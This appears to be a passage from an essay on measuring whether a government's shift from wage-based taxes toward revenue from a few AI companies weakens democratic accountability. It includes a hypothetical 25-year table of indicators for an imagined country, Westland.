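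Longer records are less detailed. *Constraints on the executive and tax revenues in the long run*, a 2022 presentation, describes a study of whether tax revenue and V-Dem's scores for courts and legislatures move together over two centuries. The hypothesis is that a long-run link is more likely for broad taxes, such as those on wages, because governments usually need people's consent to collect them. The tax figures come from Andersson and Brambor's *Financing the State* (2019), which covers 31 countries but puts all income tax in one category. The study could therefore show whether broad taxes go with stronger checks on governments, but not whether taxes on wages matter more than taxes on profits.

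Studying attempts to break the rules would test the idea of a safeguard in reserve more directly. Researchers could list the times an elected government tried to defy a court or stay in office after losing an election, then compare how often it succeeded in countries where most government revenue depended on wages and in countries where little did. The list would have to include failed attempts, which are easier to forget.

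### What each measure would show, and when

The table covers 25 years in Westland. Its last column shows the case in which the pessimists are right and the government has begun to neglect wage earners, cut public services and weaken the courts.

| Measure | Early (year 5) | Middle (year 15) | Late (year 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-linked share of revenue, 60% at the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
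| Share paid by the three AI companies, 5% at the start | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Tax reliance, as Prichard and colleagues define it | No change | No change | No change |
| People in households that receive more than they pay | More | Many more | Fewer again, after cuts |
| Tax that individuals could refuse to pay | Slightly less | Little | Little |
| Refusal margin, 0.4 at the start | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
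| How much governing badly raises the chance of losing office | No change | No change | Smaller, but only visible after several elections |
| How far policy follows wage earners' opinions | No change | Perhaps lower, within the margin of error | Lower |
| V-Dem's question on state revenue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| V-Dem's question on power by socioeconomic position | 3 | 3, perhaps 2 | 2 |
| Egalitarian Democracy Index | Steady | Steady or slightly lower | Falling |
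| Liberal Democracy Index | Steady | Steady | Beginning to fall |
| Lists of events | No entries | No entries | First entries |

Tax reliance never changes because Prichard and colleagues count taxes on private companies outside oil and mining as ordinary taxes, so Westland would appear to depend on its taxpayers throughout. The household figures would also be misleading. When the government cut services in the last stage, fewer people would receive more than they paid, so households would seem less dependent on the state.

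The labour-linked share and the refusal margin move first, but they would move in the same way if the optimists were right and the outcomes in the last column never happened. They can therefore indicate a risk, but not whether harm will follow. The first sign of harm itself would be policy becoming less responsive to wage earners, but researchers would need decades of polling data like Gilens's to confirm it.
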